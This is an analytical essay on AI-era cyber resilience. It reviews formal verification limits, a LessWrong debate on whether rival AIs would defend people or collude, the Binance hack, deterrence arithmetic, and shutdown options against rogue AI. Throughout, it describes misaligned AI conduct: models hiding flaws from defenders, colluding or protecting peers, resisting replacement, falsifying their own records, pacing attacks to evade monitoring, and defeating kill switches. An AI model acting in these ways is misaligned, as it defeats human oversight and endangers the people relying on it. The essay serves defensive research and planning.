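Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate formal verification, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois works in formal verification, so it has an interest in the idea, but the reasoning is sound for any property that someone has stated and proved. Most software still has no such proof, and the blogger astrangeattractor points out in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that organizations may not adopt verified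 code even when it exists. A clinic, for example, would have to install it just as it would any patch.

### Where a proof ends

A checked proof can still fail to guarantee what the defender wanted. Suppose the clinic's supplier wants only doctors to see patient records, and proves that only a doctor's account can open them. The AI assistant then persuades the help desk to reset a doctor's password, logs in as the doctor, and opens the records. The proof is still correct, because the specification, the exact statement the supplier proved, was about accounts rather than the people using them.

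In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They praise a case in which a model formalized a piece of software and produced 16 repairs from a couple of short prompts, but they say such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. If the same model writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can repeat one misunderstanding in all three.

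The specification can also be long. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the encryption software of the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Nobody needs to read those lines, because a small proof-checking program checks them. But the proof depends on about 26,000 other lines that describe the software's goals and how the chip behaves, and a mistake there could make the proof worthless. The proof also covers only a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

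Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets by exploiting how processors guess which instructions will come next. An error-free program could still leak its data when run on such a processor. Proofs about cryptographic software also rely on assumptions about the cryptography. A proof that a program implemented HAWK correctly would not have prevented Claude's attack, because the weakness was in HAWK itself.

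Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many things. The clinic should ask exactly which property the supplier has proved, for which version and under what assumptions. An adaptive agent blocked by a proof will look for a route the proof doesn't cover, and the help desk is an obvious one.

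### Preparing before strong models spread

Defenders have time to fix problems gradually if they get powerful models before most attackers do. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare. The buffer is temporary because the cost of matching a new capability falls after a leading developer first reaches it, so others will eventually have it whatever governments do.

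In the example with 100 flaws, suppose existing tools find 10% of the flaws and a new model finds 50%. If only defenders have the new model and they fix what they find, the number of flaws attackers can use drops from nine to five. Once attackers get the model too, that number rises to 25, unless the model mostly finds the same flaws for both sides or defenders have better tools by then. To keep the number at five, defenders would need to find and fix 90% of the flaws by the time attackers get the model.

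For computer attacks, the buffer is short and may be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag could be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

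Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so AISI's estimated delay of four to seven months would have ended between early August and early November. By November 2, open-source maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, so defenders may have had more time. But a few extra months wouldn't be enough, because the repairs would take nearly four years.

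A developer can lengthen the buffer by delaying a model's public release, as Anthropic did. It can't do so alone for long, because competitors make progress too. For example, AISI saw a similar jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. The buffer is most useful for work that defenders can finish in a few months, such as scanning the most widely used programs or adding a second login step everywhere.

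### The attacker that gets the model first

All of this assumes that attackers get the strongest models last. That is reasonable for most criminals, but it fails if the attacker is a misaligned model inside the laboratory that built it. The model could act as soon as its developer gave it tools and a task, before any outside defender had used it or heard of it. An unreleased model carried out most of the intrusion at Hugging Face, which shows that this can happen.

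The developer could use one model to build defenses against the next. Those defenses would stop most of what the newer model could do if it were only slightly more capable, but progress hasn't always been that smooth. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardened network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. Testing the network against Sol would have been a poor guide to how it would hold up against Astra. The developer could also use the new model to strengthen its defenses, but it would have to trust that the model was not helping an attacker.

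Unlike everyone else, the developer knows where the new model runs, and it can test the model on isolated computers before connecting it to anything. Protecting a few laboratories is also a much smaller job than updating every clinic. But a laboratory that finds flaws for defenders must also protect a list of those that nobody has fixed. Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding until the details are safe to release. An agent that obtained the full list from inside the company would still have thousands of flaws to choose from.

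Isolation failed at OpenAI in July, but a laboratory could improve it by formally verifying the barrier between a model and the internet. The barrier is a good candidate for verification because it can be far smaller than an office network and the laboratory can design it to be easy to verify. The proof would not cover an employee who connected the model to the internet to save time.

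## Whether AI used for defense can be trusted

A clinic can judge a spam filter by how much spam still arrives, but a model that designs the clinic's whole security system is harder to judge. If the model has an unintended goal, it could do otherwise excellent work and leave out the one repair that would interfere with that goal. Critics of resilience can therefore reasonably reply to the argument that defenders will have AI too by saying that its help is worth having only if it shares the defenders' goals.

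In July 2025, Kokotajlo reposted Vitalik Buterin's response to *AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. Other researchers joined the discussion.

### The second-strongest AI

*AI 2027* predicts cures for cancer and aging by 2029, so Buterin thinks defenses should improve quickly too. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then, even if it can't match the strongest.

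His plan still requires that no single AI control security everywhere, hack every defense at once or talk people out of protecting themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, since governments might all buy from one company or combine local and open-source technology.

To meet the last condition, Buterin wants people to have an AI on their own devices that works only for them and helps them recognize manipulation. He thinks it could be useful even if it were slightly less capable than the persuader. A modest early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Getting everyone to adopt such tools would take too long on the scenario's schedule, so he would settle for equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

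Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about superintelligent AI, responded before reading Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built one to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots. Buterin doesn't claim that defenses will appear by themselves, and he calls for much more work on them. But Yudkowsky's example does suggest that people may not build a defense even when they could.

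### No trustworthy rival

Kokotajlo agrees that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could block any particular attack by preparing for it, but he doubts that such a rival will exist. In his scenario, the leading AI companies buy up, join with or crush their competitors during 2028, and nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

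He also thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defender had missed or sabotage its preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

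Tom Davidson replied that six months should be tolerable, because a takeover and the physical defenses against it would both take years. If he is right, one lab's success at alignment would help a great deal even if the others failed, and merging all the labs into one project would be a mistake.

So far, AI has not become as concentrated as Kokotajlo expects. In April 2026, AISI saw a similar jump in hacking ability in models from two competing developers. The AI Futures Project itself noted in 2025 that the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. This evidence supports Buterin only on how many rivals there are. Both camps accept that today's systems are probably misaligned in ways that tests often miss, so a model isn't safe to rely on for defense just because it is nearly as capable as the leading one.

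Kokotajlo adds that a country could survive a first strike and still lose. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin's first condition is meant to prevent one AI from commanding such an army. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, doubted that AI-run police forces could compete with a national military, but thought the government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units would run on different systems. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could do this, but predicts it will choose not to, because it would slow the race with China and because its leaders would already believe the leading AI was aligned.

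### Whether rival AIs would help people or each other

Finnveden argues that several competing AIs won't protect people if all of them are misaligned, because they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asks why they would deal only with one another, since any one of them could go to the humans instead and expose the rest.

How much people must offer an AI to keep it from joining a plot depends on how far it trusts their promise and how much more it values a large share than a small one. In a made-up example, three AIs plan to seize power and share everything equally, with a 50% chance of success and nothing for any of them if they fail. Joining is worth a sixth of everything to each AI, on average. If an AI thinks people would keep their promise 80% of the time, people would have to offer it about 21% of everything to win it over. But an AI that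 would be nearly as satisfied with 1% as with a third would accept 1%, because it would rather have an 80% chance of getting what it wants than a 50% chance.

Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer very large shares of the future, and he points out that giving away that much would itself be a serious loss. He also expects highly capable AIs to find ways to keep some bargaining power over one another, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises.

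Larger conspiracies are harder to keep secret, but only if their members decide independently. If each AI has a 10% chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one does so is 27% in a group of three and 65% in a group of ten. If all ten make the same choice because companies trained them in similar ways, the chance stays at 10%. In staged tests described in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models evaluated acted to protect another model without being told to. This is a reason not to assume that one model will report another, although protecting another model is very different from plotting a takeover together.

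The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which three American companies are only a month apart in AI development. Agent-4, a misaligned American model, expects its developer to shut it down and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese model, also misaligned, secretly allies with Agent-4. Copies of both run throughout the Chinese company's systems, so neither can seize power alone. The two later bargain with Elara-3, an aligned American model, and get three-quarters of the universe outside Earth in return for peace.

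The story is a forecast by people who already expected cooperation among AIs, so it doesn't show how likely such an alliance is. It is useful because it describes how the alliance could hold together without trust, since each partner still depends on the other. Kokotajlo wrote that before this scenario he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do in that situation.

People would also have to work out which AI was telling the truth. In the scenario, the government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other, and human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has altered its own records. Finnveden expects that people will be unable to settle such disputes once AIs are capable enough. Davidson thinks people might still get evidence they can understand, such as proof that an AI tried to copy itself off its developer's computers.

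| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Buterin: the second-strongest AI can protect people | It is close behind, works for people, and runs defenses that the strongest AI can't control, hack or talk people out of using |
| Kokotajlo: no such protector will exist | One or two projects absorb or outrun their rivals, and their leaders trust a misaligned AI |
| Finnveden: several AIs may be no safer than one | All the leading AIs are misaligned, can communicate, and can hold one another to a bargain |
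| Davidson: one of them may side with people | People can make a credible offer that is large enough, and can recognize a truthful informer |

### What courts can promise an AI

Davidson thinks people have an advantage in making such offers because they can use courts and contracts they are already committed to upholding. AIs plotting to break the law have no court to enforce their bargain. He compares them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have undermined the rule of law.

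Present law gives people less of an advantage than this suggests. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that people and highly capable AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other did, although both would lose heavily in the fight. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so the two sides could build trust through many small trades. But they say these rights are "not a panacea" and identify several ways catastrophic conflict could still arise.

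American states are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee and counts related bills in twelve states. Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from owning property (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). In states with these laws, an AI couldn't sue someone for breaking a promise to it.

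There is a good case for such laws, since an AI with property could hire people and rent computers. But they weaken the kind of offer Davidson has in mind. A few people could instead pay the AI in advance, perhaps in cryptocurrency. The AI would then not have to rely on a court, but it would have less reason to keep its side of the deal. Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, considers any deal with a superintelligence worthless because people could neither verify nor enforce it. Davidson's argument is therefore most plausible for AIs that people can still check and punish.

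### When every defender has the same blind spot

A defending AI can also fail without any hidden goal. Suppose ten hospitals in a region use security models that each have a 5% chance of missing a new kind of attack. On average, the attack will get into 0.5 hospitals whether they use ten unrelated models or share one. With unrelated models, it will almost never get into all ten, but if they share one, there is a 5% chance that all ten will fail together and the region will have nowhere to send its patients. An adaptive agent could raise that chance by practicing on its own copy of the shared model until it found an attack the model missed.

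A second review by the same model adds little for the same reason. The Canadian company Coinkite had AI tools review the built-in software of Coldcard, its device for storing bitcoin. The tools missed a critical flaw in the way parts of the software interacted, and attackers stole more than $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The case shows the danger of treating a clean AI review as proof that software is safe, but it doesn't show that people are better reviewers, since they might have missed the flaw too.

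In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders benefit when attackers find the same flaws they do. Defenders lose that advantage if they all use the same AI model and an attacker uses a different one, because any flaws their model misses will remain open everywhere.

### How thieves used Binance's own AI tool

Defenders also create risk by giving AI tools access to important systems. The clearest example so far is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. US agencies blame the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

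*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Binance's explanation of the hack. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team found a developer tool through a search engine and downloaded it, not knowing that the attackers had tampered with it. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who else worked on the wallets.

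In September, the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves withdrawals. They emptied the first five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted.

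Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI rather than the attackers', and that none of the other steps required a model. Better AI for finding software flaws would not have helped much here, because the attackers relied on deception and overly broad permissions. Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterward. He also advises companies to promise not to punish employees who report a suspicious job interview.

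Binance also used AI to protect its customers, and in May it credited its AI security features with preventing $10.53 billion in user losses, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). Even if the company's own estimate is right, protecting customers from scams doesn't make up for giving an internal tool too much access. A security agent at the clinic would pose a similar risk if it could reset any password, because whoever controlled the agent could do the same.

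### Laws that bind only the defender

In the United States and many other countries, a company may shut down its own machines but may not break into somebody else's, even to stop an attack. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems used a Modal customer's system as a base. Hugging Face could have asked Modal to shut that system down, but could not lawfully have hacked it. Police can do more, but usually only after a crime and inside their own country. A military operation abroad could start a war.

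An AI attacker can ignore these limits. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps criminals so that governments will turn to it for policing. Elara-3 would either not consider such a plan or ask permission first. Asking permission takes time, and the Binance thieves emptied the first wallets in four minutes.

Obeying the law also brings help that an outlaw can't easily get. Banks freeze accounts, courts order companies to hand over records, and hosting companies disconnect stolen machines. In the same scenario, the government gives Elara-3's developer most of the computing power of Agent-4's developer, which lets Elara-3 overtake its rivals. Police must follow rules that criminals ignore, and they usually manage because they have more people and money. Having to obey the law is a decisive handicap only if the attacker can finish before help arrives or has more resources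 than the law-abiding side.

If governments gave defensive AI the freedom to strike back automatically, it might disable a hospital whose computers the attacker had hijacked. That freedom would also make a misaligned AI more dangerous. Hosting companies and banks could instead agree in advance on what evidence will lead them to suspend a machine or an account. That would save time without allowing anyone to break into other people's systems.

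### Defenses that require less trust

Using several suppliers reduces the danger of a shared flaw, but it takes deliberate effort because each buyer tends to choose the most popular product. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one version of the network's software from running more than half of the network. In a post republished by Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin said that the share of the leading version, Prysm, had fallen from over 70% to under 45%, and credited coordinated effort rather than the market. AI makes it easier to write alternative versions. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan* reports that he has urged programmers to use some of the time they save to write them, as well as for testing and formal verification.

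AI models from different companies may still have similar weaknesses because, as Abram Demski points out, the companies train them with similar methods and data. Using more suppliers can also give attackers more ways in. Suppose a clinic has three security agents, each with an independent 2% chance of being hijacked in a given year. If any one of them can reset passwords, the chance that a hijacker gains that power during the year is about 6%. If two agents must agree to a reset, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

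A locally run model still works if its supplier withdraws the service or is hacked, and sensitive data stays on site. Hugging Face benefited from this when it switched to GLM-5.2. But running a model locally does not remove an unintended goal it acquired in training. Wide access to open models also helps attackers. Yonathan Arbel noted in the LessWrong discussion that people already circulate "uncensored" versions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* likewise argues that open-weight models prevent concentration of power but require strong defenses against misuse.

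Narrow tools also limit the damage. A program that sorts security alerts and has no login access can't reset a doctor's password, whatever its goal and whoever controls it. It can still miss an intruder, and someone else has to respond to the alerts, which is slower than an automatic response.

Defenders need the least trust in an AI when they can check its work. If a model reports a software flaw and supplies an input that triggers it, the software's maker can run the input to confirm the flaw. A machine-checked proof similarly lets defenders confirm the exact property it covers. But if a model reports that it has found no more flaws, there is no input the maker can run to confirm that none remain.

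A misaligned defender could do the most harm by not reporting flaws it finds. If a model finds 100 flaws and hides five, a second model that independently finds 90% of flaws would almost certainly find at least one of the five and would find 4.5 on average, so the maker could fix nearly all of them. The maker still wouldn't know whether the first model had hidden the flaws or missed them, and the check would fail if the two models were cooperating.

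Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether people would notice the same kind of omission in a whole research program. Davidson thinks an AI that held back an important defense would risk being caught if human experts thought of that defense themselves. Kokotajlo expects the AI to support many impressive projects but not the few that would stop it, and expects its developers to disagree about whether the gaps meant anything. Finnveden thinks the outcome depends on how many people are suspicious, because pressure from nearly everyone at a company would be much harder to deflect than complaints from a few.

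Ruthenis argues that a superintelligence could corrupt even mathematically verified tools by exploiting errors in the proof checker or people's misunderstanding of what was proved. Using several small checkers, written by different people before the AI existed, would make checker errors harder to exploit. Misunderstandings are harder to rule out, so the safest tools are those whose effects are easy to test. For example, the clinic's staff can measure the particles in the waiting room before and after they switch on an air filter, whoever designed it.

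## Deterrence, delay and recovery when defenses are imperfect

A safe with the common TL-15 rating should hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with ordinary tools. The owner adds an alarm, counts on the police arriving in time, and insures the contents in case they don't. These protections also deter many burglars from trying. A defense that an AI agent could eventually beat may be useful in the same ways, but that depends on what the agent has to lose, how long it can wait, and whether it stops after the first attack.

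### What the attacker has to lose

In his response to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin argues that the defenses he describes could deter a superintelligent AI even if they wouldn't give people a clean victory over it. An AI that already holds a powerful position may decide not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part.

Suppose an agent compares attacking with leaving things as they are. It would gain G if the attack succeeded and lose L if it failed. If p is the chance of success, attacking pays on average only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

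p > L ÷ (G + L)

An AI that runs much of a country's industry might value that position at 900 and complete control at 1,000, so G is 100. It would lose everything it has if an attack failed, so L is 900, and attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 90%. Defenses with a 15% chance of stopping the attack would therefore deter this AI, even though an attack would probably succeed.

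The same defenses would not deter an AI that expects its operators to replace it soon, because L is then close to zero. If it thinks it has only a 5% chance of keeping its position, the position is worth 45 to it, and any attack with a better than 4.5% chance of success is worth trying. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. AI developers replace their models often, so this could be common. An agent that exists only to finish one task, like those that broke into Hugging Face for the answers to a test, has hardly any position to lose. A developer could raise L by promising to store retired models instead of deleting them, but only if the agent believed the promise and cared about being stored.

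An agent can also wait for better odds. Suppose the first AI has a 70% chance of success today and will have a 95% chance in a year. It will wait the year and then attack, because 70% of 1,000 is less than the 900 it already has, while 95% is more. The defenses have only postponed the attack.

Inspections make waiting riskier for the AI. An attack now would have a 70% chance of success, compared with 95% if the AI waited a year and was still in place. If the chance that operators will discover its intentions and remove it during that year is more than about 26%, the AI does better by attacking now. Inspections that raise the risk above that level would bring the attack forward, but they would also make it less likely to succeed.

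An agent could also weaken the defenses while it waits. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, suggests that a hostile AI could make preparing for disasters unfashionable, or design air filters that stop every virus except its own. Defenses that deter an attack this year may therefore fail to deter one next year unless people keep checking and improving them.

The 90% threshold applies to the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. An overconfident agent might attack when its real chance was 60%, and a secret defense could stop an attack but not deter it. Gruetzemacher expects resilience to deter partly by making a takeover harder to plan. That works if the added uncertainty lowers the agent's estimate. An agent that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 85% or 99% has an average chance of 92%, so it will attack unless it dislikes risk or can wait to find out more. The formula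 also depends on the agent weighing gains and losses consistently, which the language models that misplayed matching pennies did not do.

People must also be able and willing to impose the loss. If the AI estimates only a one-in-three chance that leaders would order a damaging shutdown after a failed attack, L falls from 900 to 300, and the threshold falls to 75%. Gruetzemacher argues that food reserves and backup power can deter because leaders are more likely to carry out a threat if the country can live with the consequences.

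### Time to notice an attack

A clinic can lengthen an attack by moving patient records to a separate network or requiring a second approval for large downloads. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of an hour each, every step has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the staff need three hours to respond. They can respond in time only if an alarm goes off in the first seven steps, which has a 30% chance of happening. Adding ten more steps of the same kind would raise that chance to 58%, while cutting the response time to one hour instead would raise it only to 37%.

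A patient agent can take away much of this benefit. Security software often looks for bursts of unusual activity, so an agent that takes one step a month may look like ordinary noise. If that pace reduces the chance of an alarm to 0.5% per step, the chance that any of the 20 steps sets one off is less than 10%.

Waiting inside a network is risky for the agent too, because passwords expire and companies replace old machines. If routine changes have a 5% chance each month of removing the agent's access, it has only a 36% chance of keeping that access for 20 months. The clinic could lower that chance further by rebuilding its computers from a clean copy every three months, whether or not it suspects anything. The agent would have to start over after each rebuild, unless it had also altered the clean copy.

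Some losses of control involve no break-in to detect. Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" to describe institutions depending more and more on AI over several years, until their staff have lost the skills to work without it. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a "suspended" loss of control, in which an AI system might gather resources without yet causing harm. People might not know that this was happening, or what was preventing the harm. More login steps would not help in either case, but regular audits of what AI systems own and control might.

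### Working without the computers

The best evidence on recovery comes from attacks by people. In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

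In June 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the directory that managed its network logins. One copy survived by luck in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline, and the malware had no way to search for it. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days while its staff did some of their work by hand.

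An adaptive agent could spoil even a clinic's offline backups by planning around the backup schedule. If the clinic keeps four weekly copies offline, an agent that changes a few test results every week for five weeks will have spoiled all four. The clinic can protect itself by keeping some copies for a year and comparing old records with new ones. It also has to practice restoring the records, because an untested copy may turn out to be useless.

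In the July RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies similar measures to a whole society. People who let an AI agent manage their money should keep some in an account it can't reach. Power companies and other infrastructure operators should keep older or manual ways of working, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Emergency services need communications that don't rely on AI. Data centers need a way to shut down one customer's AI without cutting off the others. Jackson warns that without preparation, responders might not work out in time what to switch off.

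Jackson's main argument for these measures is economic. If AI brings a country benefits worth 100 a year but causes damage worth 102, the country loses 2. A rival with 5% less damage gains about 3, and the difference accumulates each year. A country that adopted advanced AI second could therefore overtake the first adopter. Jackson illustrates this with hypothetical curves that also assume a 5% advantage, and makes no forecast.

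The paper covers accidents and attacks that a country can survive, and deliberately leaves out extinction and other extreme cases. It recommends that local governments add AI incidents to their emergency exercises, but reports no exercises of its own. Its most useful point for an emergency is that most of these measures work before anyone knows whether a person, a foreign government or an AI agent is responsible.

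### When containment does the damage

If an agent has spread to many computers, people may have to shut down systems they depend on. Gruetzemacher sorts such responses into three classes. The paper covers only incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against its operators, from accidental ones, such as several AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow.

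| Class | Scale of the response | If an AI resists control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data center | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches; checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1 | Restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks; cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdown orders; splitting the national network |
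| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once; cutting links across borders |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher favors automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, because the problem should end once the systems stop interacting. Against an AI that resists, people would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone.

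Gruetzemacher warns that a Class 2 response could itself disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Even a network shutdown of several days could break supply chains, and cutting the gas supply to a cold country in winter would be especially dangerous. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no government has acted on that work.

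Gruetzemacher's rule is to use a class of response once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response itself would do. That rule leaves out whether the emergency is real and whether the shutdown would work. If q is the chance that it is real and w the chance that a shutdown would stop it, a shutdown is worth ordering when

q × w × D > C

where D is the harm it would prevent and C is the harm it would cause. If D is 100, C is 20 and w is 50%, leaders should be more than 40% sure that the emergency is real. If food reserves and manual controls cut C to 10, they can act when they are only 20% sure. In a fast-moving attack, that could let them act hours or days sooner.

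The framework is conceptual, and nobody has put it into practice. It also leaves detection and verification to other work, although Gruetzemacher says a Class 2 shutdown would require extremely high confidence. Gruetzemacher wants the simpler circuit breakers to disconnect the system if anyone tampers with them, so that an agent can't keep it running by disabling the switch. But an agent could then trip the switch on purpose to cause a power cut, just as it could trigger a trading halt.

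### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. It analyzes three extreme options, without testing them, and finds that none is likely to work reliably.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so many data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other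 nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which has no single off switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to one another. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
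- **Addresses.** The system that turns website names into numerical addresses relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them American. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
- **Cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. More than 1,000 exchange points exist, however, along with private links and satellites, so some traffic would get through.

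Each of these measures would slow an AI's spread but would not remove it from the computers it had already reached. People would then have to organize the cleanup without the internet, which hospitals, banks and power companies also need.

The third option is to release other AI programs. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and another would hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, partly because the hunters could have whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. But neither kind exists yet, and a hunter given enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might also escape control.

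These findings don't apply to smaller shutdowns. Vermeer left out measures such as cutting power to a group of data centers, and suggests they would be better choices if people knew where the AI was. Vermeer concludes that governments should agree on joint plans before a crisis, and that the lack of good tools makes prevention more important.

RAND has rehearsed the decisions but not the technical measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants, playing senior US national security officials, had to discuss what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for national security and recommend a response. Such an exercise can expose disagreements about who should act, but it can't establish whether a network would shut down on command or whether a hospital could manage without it.

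### An attacker that comes back

Critics of resilience object that people who plan for recovery assume the attacker will stop. After a storm passes or a thief leaves with the money, the owner can rebuild without interruption. An agent still in the network can attack the rebuilt systems, with the advantage of having seen how people responded the first time.

Gruetzemacher makes removing the threat a separate stage before recovery. An AI could split a copy of itself among many people's phones and computers and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the copy when the news suggests that the emergency is over. If there were 500 complete copies in different places and investigators had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding them all. The surest remedies are to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected, but Gruetzemacher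 doubts that people would accept either unless the damage had been close to existential.

The critics also object that people cannot recover from a decisive loss. Stix and colleagues call the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction, "strict" loss of control, when nothing more can be done. They distinguish it from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained, and from "deviation", which causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage.

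Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios detailed enough for a damage estimate. Bounded loss was the most common kind, but four of the 12 ended in extinction. Because researchers imagined these scenarios, the counts don't indicate how likely each outcome is. They also provide little information about recovery, because the review used the same economic estimate for an event's severity and how hard it was to interrupt. A disaster that people could stop quickly would therefore be rated the same as an equally costly one that lasted longer.

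Stix and colleagues expect society to eventually give AI systems enough access to cause a serious loss of control. They think a malfunction will then probably trigger one, even if researchers solve alignment. They recommend limiting where people use AI systems, which tools the systems have and how the systems may use those tools. They also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but they did not test any.

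Whether a serious loss of control becomes almost certain over time depends on whether people learn from smaller incidents. If the risk stays at 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 64%. If people learn enough to cut the risk by a tenth every year, the 50-year chance falls to about 18%. Recovery makes that learning possible, but only after incidents that people survive with their institutions intact.

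Viliam doubts that survival alone would be enough. People in a bunker might stay alive for decades, but they would reveal themselves as soon as they tried to do anything, and to win they would have to build a stronger economy than the AI's.

Recovery plans can't answer this objection, so Gruetzemacher also proposes measures meant to make a decisive loss impossible. Robots would stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into the hardware. Power plants would have physical off switches that no software could override, and restarting a plant would require two people on site. The proposal builds on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics and computation. *Hardening against AI takeover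 is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about their work, adds that such safeguards would also protect against anyone who used an obedient superintelligence to seize power.

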